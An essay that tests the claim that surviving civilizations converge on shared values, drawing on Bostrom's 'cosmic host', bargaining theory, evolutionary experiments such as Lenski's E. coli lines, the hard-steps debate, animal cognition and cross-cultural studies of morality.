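The early races are the most convincing, since chemistry is the same everywhere. But even a contest that leaves one winner on each planet reduces variety only within planets, not between them. If a thousand towns each hold a lottery, the thousand winners need not have anything in common. The winners on different planets will be alike only in whatever helped them win, and Riché's guesses about that (ambition, technical skill, a wealthy background) are mostly about how people get things done rather than what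 they ultimately want. They also look a lot like a description of today's technology industry. Riché presents the post as a shallow review and states that it leaves out the arguments against its claim.

His conclusion also starts from the default assumption that, if we know nothing that distinguishes our future civilization from others, we should expect them all to produce about equally valuable results. That may be sensible when someone has to make a decision, but it only reflects our ignorance. The results could still differ greatly, just as two sealed boxes may contain very different things even when we have the same expectations about both.

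Several of these writers expect artificial superintelligence to carry a civilization's values into space. The last race Riché describes is between the people who influence the first such machines. Buhler thinks that if the makers fix their machines' values permanently, selection within the civilization stops and only selection between civilizations remains. Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's thesis, added that some species will fail to give their machines the values they intended, which would probably undo some of the earlier selection by crises and competition. Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all such failures go in the same direction, so that machines from unrelated planets would share a goal because their makers had made the same mistake.

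### The cosmic host

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos as a whole. He thinks one probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. For example, the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilizations, or we may be living in someone's simulation. He argues that if the host's members share norms, we have both moral and selfish reasons to respect those norms.

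Bostrom describes two ways in which members could come to share norms. They might converge on the same preferences, perhaps because sufficiently enlightened minds always do, or because advanced technology pushes every society the same way. Or they might coordinate without converging, keeping their different preferences as countries do when they sign a treaty. Human societies have not converged so far, but Bostrom considers this weak evidence against future convergence because conditions will change so much. He is right, though he gives no evidence that future conditions would bring values together.

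A critical essay from 2026, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, sets out the assumptions behind Bostrom's case as a ladder, in which each rung depends on the ones before it:

1. Some version of rationality is a useful guide to how these civilizations think.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
4. Some of these preferences bind us morally, or give us a selfish reason to comply.
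5. A superintelligence could find out what the preferences are.

The essay casts doubt on even the first rung. Animals do well with simple rules that suit their surroundings, and an alien mind could be very well adapted to its world without having anything we would recognize as a norm. The second rung is difficult too. Civilizations in contact can make rules for each other, but perhaps only rules they can check at the border, and if one side is much stronger, the result is closer to domination. At a distance of 100 million light years, asking a question and receiving the answer takes 200 million years. Civilizations that cannot talk might still cooperate by working out what the others would decide, but this requires them to think in similar ways, which is already in doubt at the first rung.

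### Why a bargain is not a discovery

Suppose all these obstacles disappear and the old civilizations end up following one code. Whether that supports the convergence argument depends on how they came to follow it. One way to find out is to ask what would change the code.

Imagine that two civilizations both want the 100 galaxies that lie between them. One wants to leave them wild and the other wants to turn them into computers. A war would leave each with 40 galaxies and destroy 20. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind. In the simplest case, where each side just wants as many galaxies as possible, both get what they would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves:

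$$\text{share of A} = d_A + \frac{100 - d_A - d_B}{2}$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the numbers of galaxies that A and B would each hold after a war. If each would hold 40, the bargain gives them 50 each. If A then invents a better weapon, so that a war would leave A with 60 galaxies and B with 20, the bargain gives A 70 and B 30.

Both civilizations might come to call the border just, and after a million years they might sincerely believe it. But the border moved because of a weapon. Neither side learned anything about whether wild galaxies are better than computers, and they still disagree about it. If they had discovered a moral truth, a new weapon would have given them no reason to revise it. (They would also need a shared knowledge of physics to predict how the war would go, so the bargain may be evidence of some practical agreement.)

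Bostrom recognizes that cosmic norms could depend on power. The voting schemes he lists for the host include one vote per civilization, one vote per joule of energy, and more votes for the more powerful. The first would give the quiet majority control over the norms, while the second would give control to whichever civilization had taken the most stars.

This makes one of his reasons for deference less persuasive. He suggests that if morality is independent of what anyone wants, we should mostly defer to the host's opinions, since its members know far more than we do about almost everything else. That is reasonable if they formed their moral opinions separately, by a process that tends to reach the truth. But a thousand civilizations that hold a view because they all signed the same treaty provide no more evidence for it than one does. If they hold it because their ancestors expanded fastest,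 their agreement is mainly evidence of what helps a civilization expand.

He also mentions the possibility that cosmic norms are part of what morality is. The old civilizations could not then be wrong about morality as a group, because their agreement would make the code true. But moral truth would then depend on their agreement, so it would not be objective in the sense premise 1 requires.

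## The record of life on Earth

We can't observe civilizations competing for galaxies, but we can study life on Earth, which has been evolving for more than three and a half billion years in millions of separate lineages. If those lineages keep arriving at the same solutions, we have some reason to expect species on different planets to converge too.

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that came afterwards and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time, even in a million replays. Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould described the experiment in two ways. Sometimes the replay started from identical conditions, which tests the effect of chance, and sometimes from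 slightly different ones, which tests how much small differences matter later. Life on another planet would start from completely different conditions, so it is a harder test of convergence than either replay.

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose work on early animal fossils Gould's book celebrated, came to the opposite conclusion. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that life has surprisingly few workable options. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved into burrowers, tree-dwellers and specialists in fast streams. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs that include the ancestors of birds. Some single-celled plankton even have an eye with a lens. He believes something very like a human was inevitable. He also jokes that alien visitors would probably ask whether we had stopped killing millions of people for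 the sake of daft ideologies. This implies that the aliens have stopped, but his evidence from frogs and dinosaurs gives no reason to think they would have.

Counterexamples to convergence are easy to find. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the bird uses its beak and the lemur its teeth and a long, thin finger. Jonathan Losos, who co-wrote the review, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that adding to the lists of examples and counterexamples is no longer useful, and that biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not others. Part of the answer seems to be ancestry. Blount and colleagues conclude that closely related lineages often evolve the same solution, while distant ones are more likely to differ. This counts against the convergence argument, because species from different planets would presumably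 be unrelated.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) reports that someone in his laboratory has moved 1 per cent of each culture into fresh liquid every day since then. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, researchers freeze the leftover culture. The bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can restart evolution from any of these samples.

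The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. After 50,000 generations they grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor on glucose, their main food, and their cells had become larger. Within about 2,000 generations, all twelve had also lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar that the flasks do not contain. Vaughn Cooper and his colleagues showed in 2001 that losing the ribose genes gave the bacteria a small advantage. But a mobile piece of DNA beside those genes made them unusually easy to lose, and all twelve populations had inherited it. The populations therefore changed alike partly because of their shared ancestry and partly because of their shared environment.

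Populations can also be similarly successful despite underlying differences. In the many experiments that Blount and colleagues reviewed, populations were most alike in how well they grew and less alike in the traits and genes responsible. Populations that did equally well in the environment where they had evolved often differed in how well they did in other environments. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that all of Lenski's bacterial populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, so they had not reached a common end point.

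The greatest difference between the flasks involves citrate. The liquid contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) trace this to 1950, when the inventors of the recipe added extra citrate to make penicillin kill unwanted bacteria more reliably. Later laboratories kept copying the recipe after they no longer needed the extra citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to do so, and it grew to several times its previous size. The other eleven had still not done so after 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

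If this population had simply been lucky enough to get one very rare mutation, bacteria from any point in its history should have had the same tiny chance of getting it. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by replaying evolution from the frozen samples. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain. Of the 270 bacteria from different times that they used to start replays, 13 produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations must have made citrate use more likely to evolve.

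*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) then showed how the change happened. *E. coli* already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. One cell accidentally duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The first citrate users could hardly grow on citrate. Further mutations made their descendants better at using it, and those descendants took over the population after generation 33,000.

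To find out why this took so long, Leon and colleagues put the crucial change into earlier strains. In the original strain it seemed to increase fitness by about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference they could measure. But it was harmful in 11 of the 23 strains they tested from later in the experiment, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent. They think competition kept the change from spreading at the start, because other mutations offered larger and quicker gains. Starting from one cell in five million, a mutant that grows 1 per cent faster needs about 2,200 generations to match the rest in number, while one that grows 10 per cent faster needs about 220. Some of the quick gains then made the change harmful, until later mutations made it useful again. Competition therefore led the bacteria away from a large food supply that had been within reach from the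 beginning. The same could happen with ideas, if profitable ones spread before a less profitable one that would have prevented a disaster.

Critics say the experiment exaggerates the role of history. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue that another strain of *E. coli* would probably have quickly evolved the ability to use citrate in all twelve flasks. In 2016, they and Dustin Van Hofwegen reported that *E. coli* could evolve this ability in as few as 12 generations when it had little else to eat. Conway Morris adds that most other microbes can use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* sometimes acquires the ability on small loops of DNA. He accepts that history mattered in Lenski's flask but calls it "of only parochial relevance".

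He is right about citrate, because the planet has vast numbers of microbes and some of them can pass genes to others. If one population doesn't evolve the innovation, another will. A civilization facing nuclear war or an engineered plague has much less time and may have no other civilization to learn from.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

Intelligence has evolved in distantly related animals. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Octopuses and mammals separated more than 500 million years ago, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes their common ancestor as presumably a tiny, unintelligent marine worm. Chimpanzees separated from our own lineage only about six or seven million years ago, so most of what we share with them comes from inheritance rather than convergence.

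Crows and apes solve some of the same problems. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four rooks, which belong to the crow family, a tube of water with a worm floating out of reach. The rooks dropped in stones until the water rose far enough. In 2007 Natacha Mendes and her colleagues gave five orangutans a similar tube with a peanut in it, and all five fetched water in their mouths and spat it into the tube.

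Neither result proves that the animals understood why the water rose. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and her colleagues tested New Caledonian crows on several versions of the task. The crows chose sinking objects over floating ones, and tubes of water over tubes of sand. But they failed when stones dropped into one tube raised the water in another through a hidden connection. They seem to have practical knowledge of things they can see and handle, but much less grasp of hidden causes, which are the ones that matter in many developmental crises.

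Octopuses and their relatives show intelligence in different ways. In 2009 Julian Finn and his colleagues described octopuses in Indonesia that carried halved coconut shells across the sea floor and later assembled them into a shelter. In a 2021 experiment by Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues, cuttlefish passed up immediate food and waited, sometimes for about two minutes, for food they preferred.

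All three groups also have some sense of number. The chimpanzee Ai learned to label sets of up to six objects with the right numeral, as Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 1985. Cuttlefish can tell four shrimp from five. In 2015 Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder found cells in crows' brains that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Monkeys' brains also have such cells, although the two kinds of brain are built quite differently.

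Most of the number ability found in animals is a sense of roughly how many things there are, which gets less reliable as the numbers get larger and closer together. Marvin Minsky's argument that any search would find arithmetic was about exact counting, which even humans may need culture to learn. In 2004 Pierre Pica and his colleagues reported that speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no exact words for numbers above five, could compare large groups of dots well but had trouble with exact subtraction. The animal evidence therefore suggests that aliens would notice quantity, but it is weaker support for the claim that they would have arithmetic.

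As far as anyone can tell, technology that accumulates over generations has arisen only once. In 2012 Lewis Dean and his colleagues looked for its beginnings using a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the previous one and giving a better reward. After more than 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of young children, at least two children reached it, helped by teaching, copying and sharing. The difference may not be absolute, because in 2024 two teams reported that chimpanzees and bumblebees could learn from others a trick they had failed to discover alone. But neither species has built a long series of improvements.

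Such a series also requires each generation to learn from the last. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so each generation has to start again. An octopus might be as good at solving problems as a crow and still have no way to pass on what it learned. Without technology that accumulates, an animal cannot build the weapons or factories that cause a developmental crisis. The abilities that have converged on Earth therefore appear long before a species faces a survival test like those in premise 3.

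### How separate the lineages are

Even the lineages that separated earliest started with much in common. Crows and octopuses think with nerve cells, which their common ancestor already had. By one widely quoted estimate, eyes evolved independently about 40 times, but flies and mice use versions of the same gene to start building them. Walter Gehring's group showed in 1995 that the mouse gene could make a fly grow extra eyes. These animals evolved different eyes from some of the same parts. They also had the same sunlight to see by, and because light travels in straight lines, there are only a few good ways to form an image.

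Conway Morris treats such old parts as a sign that complex animals were likely. For example, plants make acetylcholine, a chemical that animals use to carry signals between nerve cells, and a growing bamboo shoot can contain 80 times as much of it as a rat's brain. This is a good reason to think nervous systems could evolve easily from cells that already existed on Earth, but it does not show that other kinds of life would begin with cells like those.

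All known life descends from one ancestor and has lived on one planet. If a crow, an ape and an octopus all treat the world as a collection of solid objects, the reason may be that any mind would, or that all three live among solid objects and have similar nerve cells. Colin McGinn's imagined scientists on a liquid planet might not see the world that way. The many examples of convergence on Earth are good evidence of what this kind of life tends to do on this kind of planet, but much weaker evidence about life in general.

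### The dispute over hard steps

The number of species that ever reach a crisis depends partly on how hard it is to evolve intelligence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that it must be extremely hard. Humans appeared about halfway through the sun's ten-billion-year life. Evolution and the burning of a star are unrelated, he thought, so it would be a strange coincidence if they normally took about the same time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it usually takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most stars would then burn out before intelligence evolved on their planets, and intelligent beings would appear only on the few planets where evolution was unusually quick.

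Carter's argument depends on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors are there to observe the evidence. We were bound to find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets are, so we can infer little from our own existence about how likely intelligence is to evolve.

He proposed that evolution had to get through one or two "hard steps", each of which usually takes longer than the time available. Later writers suggested more. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals with many cells, and humans. If $n$ hard steps have to happen in order while a planet is habitable for a time $T$, then on the rare planets where they all happen, the average gap between steps is

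$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

and the average time left after the last one is the same. This holds even if one step is far harder than another, because planets where any step took its usual time never produced observers. With five steps and 5.6 billion years, the gaps should average about 930 million years. The five candidates are on average 840 million years apart, and Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left.

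The match is less impressive than it looks. The model allows individual gaps to differ from the average by about 800 million years, so many other histories would have fitted too. People also chose the candidates after looking at Earth's history.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The main evidence for hard steps is that each seems to have happened only once, but a step can look unique without being unlikely, because other cases may have died out and left no trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into the part that carries out photosynthesis. They later realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had begun doing the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years earlier and then gone extinct,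 we would probably not know they had existed.

The first species to take a step may also prevent others from taking it. Early life could have outcompeted any new life that appeared, and it later added oxygen to the air, which removed the conditions in which it had begun. Humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers disagree about this. If technological species usually prevent rivals from arising, a planet will usually have at most one at a time, however likely such species are to evolve.

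Oxygen could also explain why humans arrived so late. Mills and colleagues estimate that humans need more than half the present amount of oxygen in the air, based on the highest places where people live permanently. An open fire needs about 88 per cent of the present amount. The air did not reliably contain enough for fire until about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through Earth's history so far. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that might have delayed us. If a lack of oxygen delayed us, we arrived fairly soon after the planet became suitable, and there was no coincidence for Carter to explain.

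They present this as an alternative that astronomers could test, not as a refutation of Carter. If they are right, many old planets like Earth should have plenty of oxygen. But the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely, in which case the hard step would be geological instead of biological. Oxygen also doesn't explain why only one of the many large-brained animals of the past 50 million years began to accumulate technology.

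The dispute matters greatly for premise 4, that enough technological species arise and survive. Suppose that the Galaxy has two billion habitable planets, as Sebastian von Hoerner thought, and that five steps lead to technology. If life has an even chance of completing each step in time, about 60 million planets will produce a technological species. If the chance is one in a hundred for each step, the expected number is 0.2, so most galaxies like ours would have none.

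### Intelligence as a passing phase

A species that becomes intelligent may not stay that way. Milan Ćirković's *Permanence* takes this idea from Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel of the same name. Natural selection preserves a trait only while it is useful. Conscious thought helps a species deal with unexpected problems, but the species no longer needs to think about anything it has completely mastered, just as we can throw a stone without doing ballistics. In the novel, starfaring species come to run their machines by instinct. Eventually some of their descendants do not need the machines either, and they replace the others because they are as well adapted to their surroundings as crocodiles are to a swamp. One civilization discovers that this happened to all its predecessors and tries to escape the same fate, but fails.

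Ćirković finds a related idea in a 1987 paper by the palaeontologist David Raup, who suggested that animals on other planets might have evolved to communicate by radio. Their signals would probably last much longer than a civilization's, because culture changes faster than instinct.

If Schroeder is right, the convergence argument fails because it depends on the oldest survivors having learned the most. They might instead have stopped having beliefs about physics or ethics, while living in a way that fits the world well enough not to destroy them. Premise 3 could therefore be true without the survivors agreeing about anything, since they would have no beliefs to compare.

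Traits do disappear when they stop being useful. Lenski's bacteria lost the ability to use ribose, and fish in several separate caves in Mexico lost their eyes. Intelligence also takes a lot of energy, since the human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. But unlike a cave, which stays dark, technology keeps creating new problems that require intelligence to solve. A species that ran its reactors by instinct would be in trouble the first time one failed in an unfamiliar way. A technological species could lose its intelligence safely only if less intelligent individuals had more descendants for thousands of generations and nothing unexpected went badly wrong in that time.

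Ćirković does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he mentions serious weaknesses. A civilization that knew of the danger could build many layers of protection and keep adding new ones as each eventually failed. Sudden catastrophes could also matter more than gradual adaptation, as they did in Earth's mass extinctions. Human history is still too short to provide much evidence either way. We have lived in cities for about 6,000 years, or roughly 240 generations, while Lenski's bacteria took up to 2,000 generations to lose the ability to use a single sugar.

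## The record of human societies

Human history offers a rough test of the convergence argument, because some peoples lost touch with one another for thousands of years and built states, calendars and moral codes separately. The longest separation between large populations was between the Americas and the Old World. People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed or wrote, as far as we know. They seem to have had no contact with the rest of humanity until 1492, apart from Arctic peoples who crossed the Bering Strait, a short Norse visit around AD 1000 and some contact with Polynesians about two centuries later.

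History provides much better evidence about whether separate societies reach the same beliefs than about whether societies with truer beliefs last longer.

### Zero, eclipses and the shape of the Earth

The Maya and their neighbours dated monuments by counting the days from a fixed starting point. They wrote the count in places, as we do, but each place was worth 20 times the one below it. (The third was an exception, worth 18 times the second, so that it stood for 360 days.) A date that modern scholars write as 9.17.0.0.0 therefore means

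$$9 \times 144{,}000 + 17 \times 7{,}200 = 1{,}418{,}400$$

days. This system needs a sign for an empty place, and the Maya were carving one by AD 357.

Babylonian scribes were writing numbers by place, in base 60, by about 2000 BC, and much later they too added a sign for an empty place. In India, Brahmagupta treated zero as a number in its own right, and in 628 he gave rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying with it. (He also said that zero divided by zero is zero, which mathematicians no longer accept.)

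The Maya almost certainly invented zero independently of the Old World. The Indian zero may not be independent of the Babylonian one, because Greek astronomers borrowed Babylonian numerals, and Greek astronomy reached India before Brahmagupta was born. Inca officials recorded numbers in base ten by the position of knots on a string, and left a gap for zero. This may be another independent invention, but nobody knows whether the idea had spread within the Americas.

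These cases give some support to Marvin Minsky's expectation that any search would find the same arithmetic, although they all involve humans, who share the same kind of brain and have ten fingers. They don't support the idea that survival depends on finding it, since the Egyptians and Romans ran large, long-lived states without place value.

Babylonian, Chinese and Maya astronomers all learned that eclipses follow regular cycles. The Babylonians noticed that eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years. Chinese astronomers of the Han dynasty used a cycle of 135 months. The eclipse table in the Dresden Codex, one of the few surviving Maya books, covers 405 months, exactly three of the Chinese cycles. It counts 11,960 days in those months, so its average month is only about 24 seconds too long. In 2025 John Justeson and Justin Lowry argued that the Maya kept such tables accurate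 by starting a new one after 358 months, or occasionally after 223, the Babylonian interval.

These societies all found these numbers because they observed the same Moon. An eclipse can happen only when the Moon is new or full near one of the two points where its path crosses the Sun's. In 223 lunar months, or 6,585.3 days, the Moon also returns to the same crossing point almost exactly 242 times, so the pattern of eclipses repeats. Anyone who keeps good records for long enough can discover this without knowing why it happens. Mesopotamian scholars took some eclipses as a sign that the king would die, and put a substitute on the throne to protect him until the danger had passed.

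Many other discoveries that people made separately were less independent than they look. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made at about the same time. But most of these people belonged to one scientific tradition. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, had both read Thomas Malthus on population before they thought of natural selection.

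Separate traditions could also make the same kind of observation and draw opposite conclusions. In the third century BC, Eratosthenes reported that the midsummer sun was directly overhead at Syene in Egypt, but 7.2 degrees from overhead at Alexandria, 5,000 stadia to the north. He assumed the sun was very far away, so the difference had to come from the curve of the Earth. Since 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, he calculated that the Earth was 250,000 stadia around.

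Chinese astronomers also compared shadows at different places, but most of them took the Earth to be flat. On a flat Earth, the shadows differ because the sun is near. Eratosthenes' own figures would then put it at a height of

$$h = \frac{5000}{\tan 7.2^\circ} \approx 39{,}600 \text{ stadia}$$

The *Zhoubi suanjing*, a Chinese text about two thousand years old, assumes a flat Earth in this way and puts the sun 80,000 li above the ground. Distinguishing a flat Earth from a round one takes a third measurement. At 25,000 stadia from Syene, the sun should be 36 degrees from overhead if the Earth is round and about 32 degrees if it is flat. In the 720s, the monk Yi Xing organised measurements along a north-south line and found that the traditional rule about shadows was wrong. Most Chinese astronomers still believed in a flat Earth until Jesuit missionaries arrived some nine centuries later.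 They changed their minds largely because of what the Jesuits taught them, so this is a case of copying rather than convergence.

China had some of the largest and best-organised states in the world during the two thousand years it was wrong about the shape of the Earth. The mistake did no harm because its farmers, generals and tax collectors did not need to know the shape. Two thousand years is a long time to be wrong about something so basic, though it is short on the timescale of the convergence argument.

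### Seven rules in sixty societies

The most systematic evidence on morality comes from Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). *Is It Good to Cooperate?* tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory to identify several such problems and derives seven kinds of behaviour that help solve them: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. If the theory is right, people should consider all seven good wherever the problems arise.

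They used an archive of anthropologists' reports and a sample of 60 societies, chosen from six regions to limit the number that had inherited or borrowed their customs from one another. From 603 sources they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read them all and judged whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had marked as relevant. Of the resulting 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed a man was not afraid of the owner.

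The result is striking, though the method made exceptions hard to find. The phrase "property rights" alone counted as approval of property. Under the theory, a society can also condemn one kind of cooperation when it conflicts with a more important one. Curry and colleagues explain Chuuk this way, since they think boldness outweighed ownership there. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, asked what evidence would count against the theory.

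There is also much less data for some rules than for others. Respect for property appears in 54 of the 60 societies, but the fair division of disputed goods appears in only nine. Neither rule has a counterexample. If we treat the societies as independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 5 per cent of all societies reject the property rule, but for fair division the limit is 28 per cent. Fair division may have been recorded so rarely because it was hard to recognise. The third reader kept counting ordinary sharing as fair division and at first agreed poorly with the other two.

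In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "mediator" for fairness, and measured how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The frequencies differed only slightly between regions, and between hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers.

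Counting words is a crude way to detect a moral rule. When Alfano and colleagues compared the computer's results with the earlier readings, they found the computer had flagged 110 of the 138 paragraphs about duties to family, but also 469 that were about something else. The table shows how these errors affected the totals for the original 60 societies.

| Behaviour | Societies where readers found it | Societies where the computer found it |
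|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% |
| Property | 90% | 85% |

They argue that the computer probably overcounts the rules by about the same amount everywhere, so the rules should be roughly as common in the other 196 societies as in the first 60. This argument is plausible but indirect. The second study is also not an independent check on the first, because Oliver Scott Curry worked on both and both used the same archive.

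The larger search also found more exceptions. According to one report, the !Kung of southern Africa place no value on fighting and admire only healers. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal from other houses.

### Shared truths or shared problems

The seven rules that Curry and colleagues counted are very general. Avenging an injury and forgiving someone who apologises both count as reciprocity. Going to war for one's group counts as loyalty, and respect for property may stop at the group's border. Two clans that raid each other's cattle and avenge each other's killings could therefore agree on all seven rules. A moral realist could say that these societies agree because they have all seen the same moral truths, but that would explain agreement only at this general level.

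Curry and colleagues could record only whether a rule was present, not how strongly people held it or which rule they followed when two conflicted. Their impression was that these priorities differed a good deal between societies. Some put family before the wider group, others did the reverse, and some felt bound to take revenge even when it would split the community. The philosopher David Wong gives an example of such conflicts from Chinese thought. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while his later follower Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Wong doubts that every such conflict has a single correct resolution. If he is right, surviving civilizations might all recognise the same considerations and still never agree on what to do.

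Moral questions that have little to do with cooperation offer one way to separate the two explanations. If people were perceiving moral truth, they should agree on those questions too. Bloom observes that people everywhere seem to care about sex and the treatment of the dead, but they don't necessarily agree about them. Herodotus tells a story in which the Persian king Darius asks some Greeks what it would take to make them eat their dead fathers, and asks some Indians, who did eat theirs, what it would take to make them burn their dead instead. Both groups are horrified. The story may be invented, but funeral customs do vary this much.

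*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* makes the related criticism that the cooperation theory neglects disgust and purity. Curry and his co-authors reply that people treat disgust as a moral matter only when it helps them cooperate, for example by keeping corpses from spreading disease. That could explain why every society has some rule about corpses, but not why some societies burn them and others bury them.

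Societies that face the same problem of cooperation can also settle into different habits, including bad ones. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically that people can keep almost any custom going by punishing those who break it, if punishing does little harm to the punisher and much harm to the punished. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann and his colleagues reported an experiment in 16 cities that let people pay into a common fund and then punish one another. In some cities, players punished those who had contributed generously as well as those who had not, and cooperation stayed low.

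Societies can also solve a shared problem with beliefs that cannot all be true. *Gods are watching and so what?* reviews the theory that people cooperate better when they believe a god punishes wrongdoing. Larger and more stratified societies are more likely to have such beliefs, but their gods differ, as do the gods' commands. If belief in a watchful god helps a society to grow, selection has favoured many incompatible theologies because they had the same effect on behaviour.

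The same paper warns about studies that reduce anthropologists' reports to codes, because the missing information is not missing at random. In 2021, a team that had used such a database to date the first moralising gods withdrew its article after critics showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence. The warning also applies to the seven rules. Curry and colleagues found more of these rules in societies that anthropologists had described at greater length, which suggests that they missed some. Half of their sources date from after 1967, when many of the societies had already been in contact with missionaries and colonial officials for generations.

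Shared problems of cooperation therefore explain the pattern better than shared insight does. Aliens could still converge with us to some extent if they too raise children, own things and quarrel over property, but a species that never owned anything would have no use for rules about theft.

### Clans, canoes and empires

Human groups can die out, which makes it possible to measure selection among them. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected anthropologists' records of how often groups died out in New Guinea. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared every 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7 per cent.

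A simplified calculation shows how fast a useful trait could spread at these rates. Suppose that a tenth of the clans have a trait that protects them completely, and that a fraction $e$ of the rest disappears in each generation. The odds that a clan has the trait are then multiplied by $1/(1-e)$ each time, and the number of generations it takes to rise from a tenth of clans to nine tenths is

$$n = \frac{\ln 81}{-\ln(1-e)}$$

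At the median rate, this is about 24 generations, or 600 years. At the highest rate it is about 300 years, and at the lowest nearly 7,000. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated 500 to 1,000 years with a more careful model. They concluded that selection among groups is too slow to explain the many cultural changes that happen faster than that.

Unlike the civilizations in the convergence argument, a clan usually disappears because it loses a war and its members go to live with relatives elsewhere, taking their beliefs with them. The clans of one people also share a language and most of their customs, so selection has few differences to act on. Turchin points out that whole peoples, whose cultures differ more, hardly ever disappear in New Guinea, where over a thousand languages survive. He thinks mountains and thick forest kept wars small. On open grassland such as the Eurasian steppe, by contrast,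 one people after another spread its language over thousands of kilometres. Selection in New Guinea was therefore strong only among groups with similar beliefs.

Even where selection is strong, it may act on only a small part of a culture. In 2008 Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich compared canoes from different Polynesian island groups. Features that affected how a canoe sailed changed more slowly than its decorations, as we would expect if crews with badly designed canoes drowned or failed to catch fish. Builders may also have copied the canoes that worked, which would have the same effect. For most of history, beliefs about the shape of the Earth were like the decorations, because being wrong had little practical effect. They began to matter for survival only when people tried to sail around the world.

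States leave better records than clans. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. Under that distribution, an old empire was as likely to fall in the next year as a young one, and only about 1 per cent would last 1,000 years. In 2023 Marten Scheffer and his colleagues analysed more than 300 premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose during a state's first two centuries and then levelled off.

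If survival selected for wisdom, the death rate of states should fall with age as the more foolish ones disappeared, but neither study found that. Foolish states may still have tended to disappear sooner, but if so, something else outweighed the effect. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who also worked on the 2023 study, blames growing inequality for many collapses and argues that ordinary people were often healthier afterwards. If he is right, a state can fall because of how it distributes wealth and power, regardless of what its scholars believe about nature.

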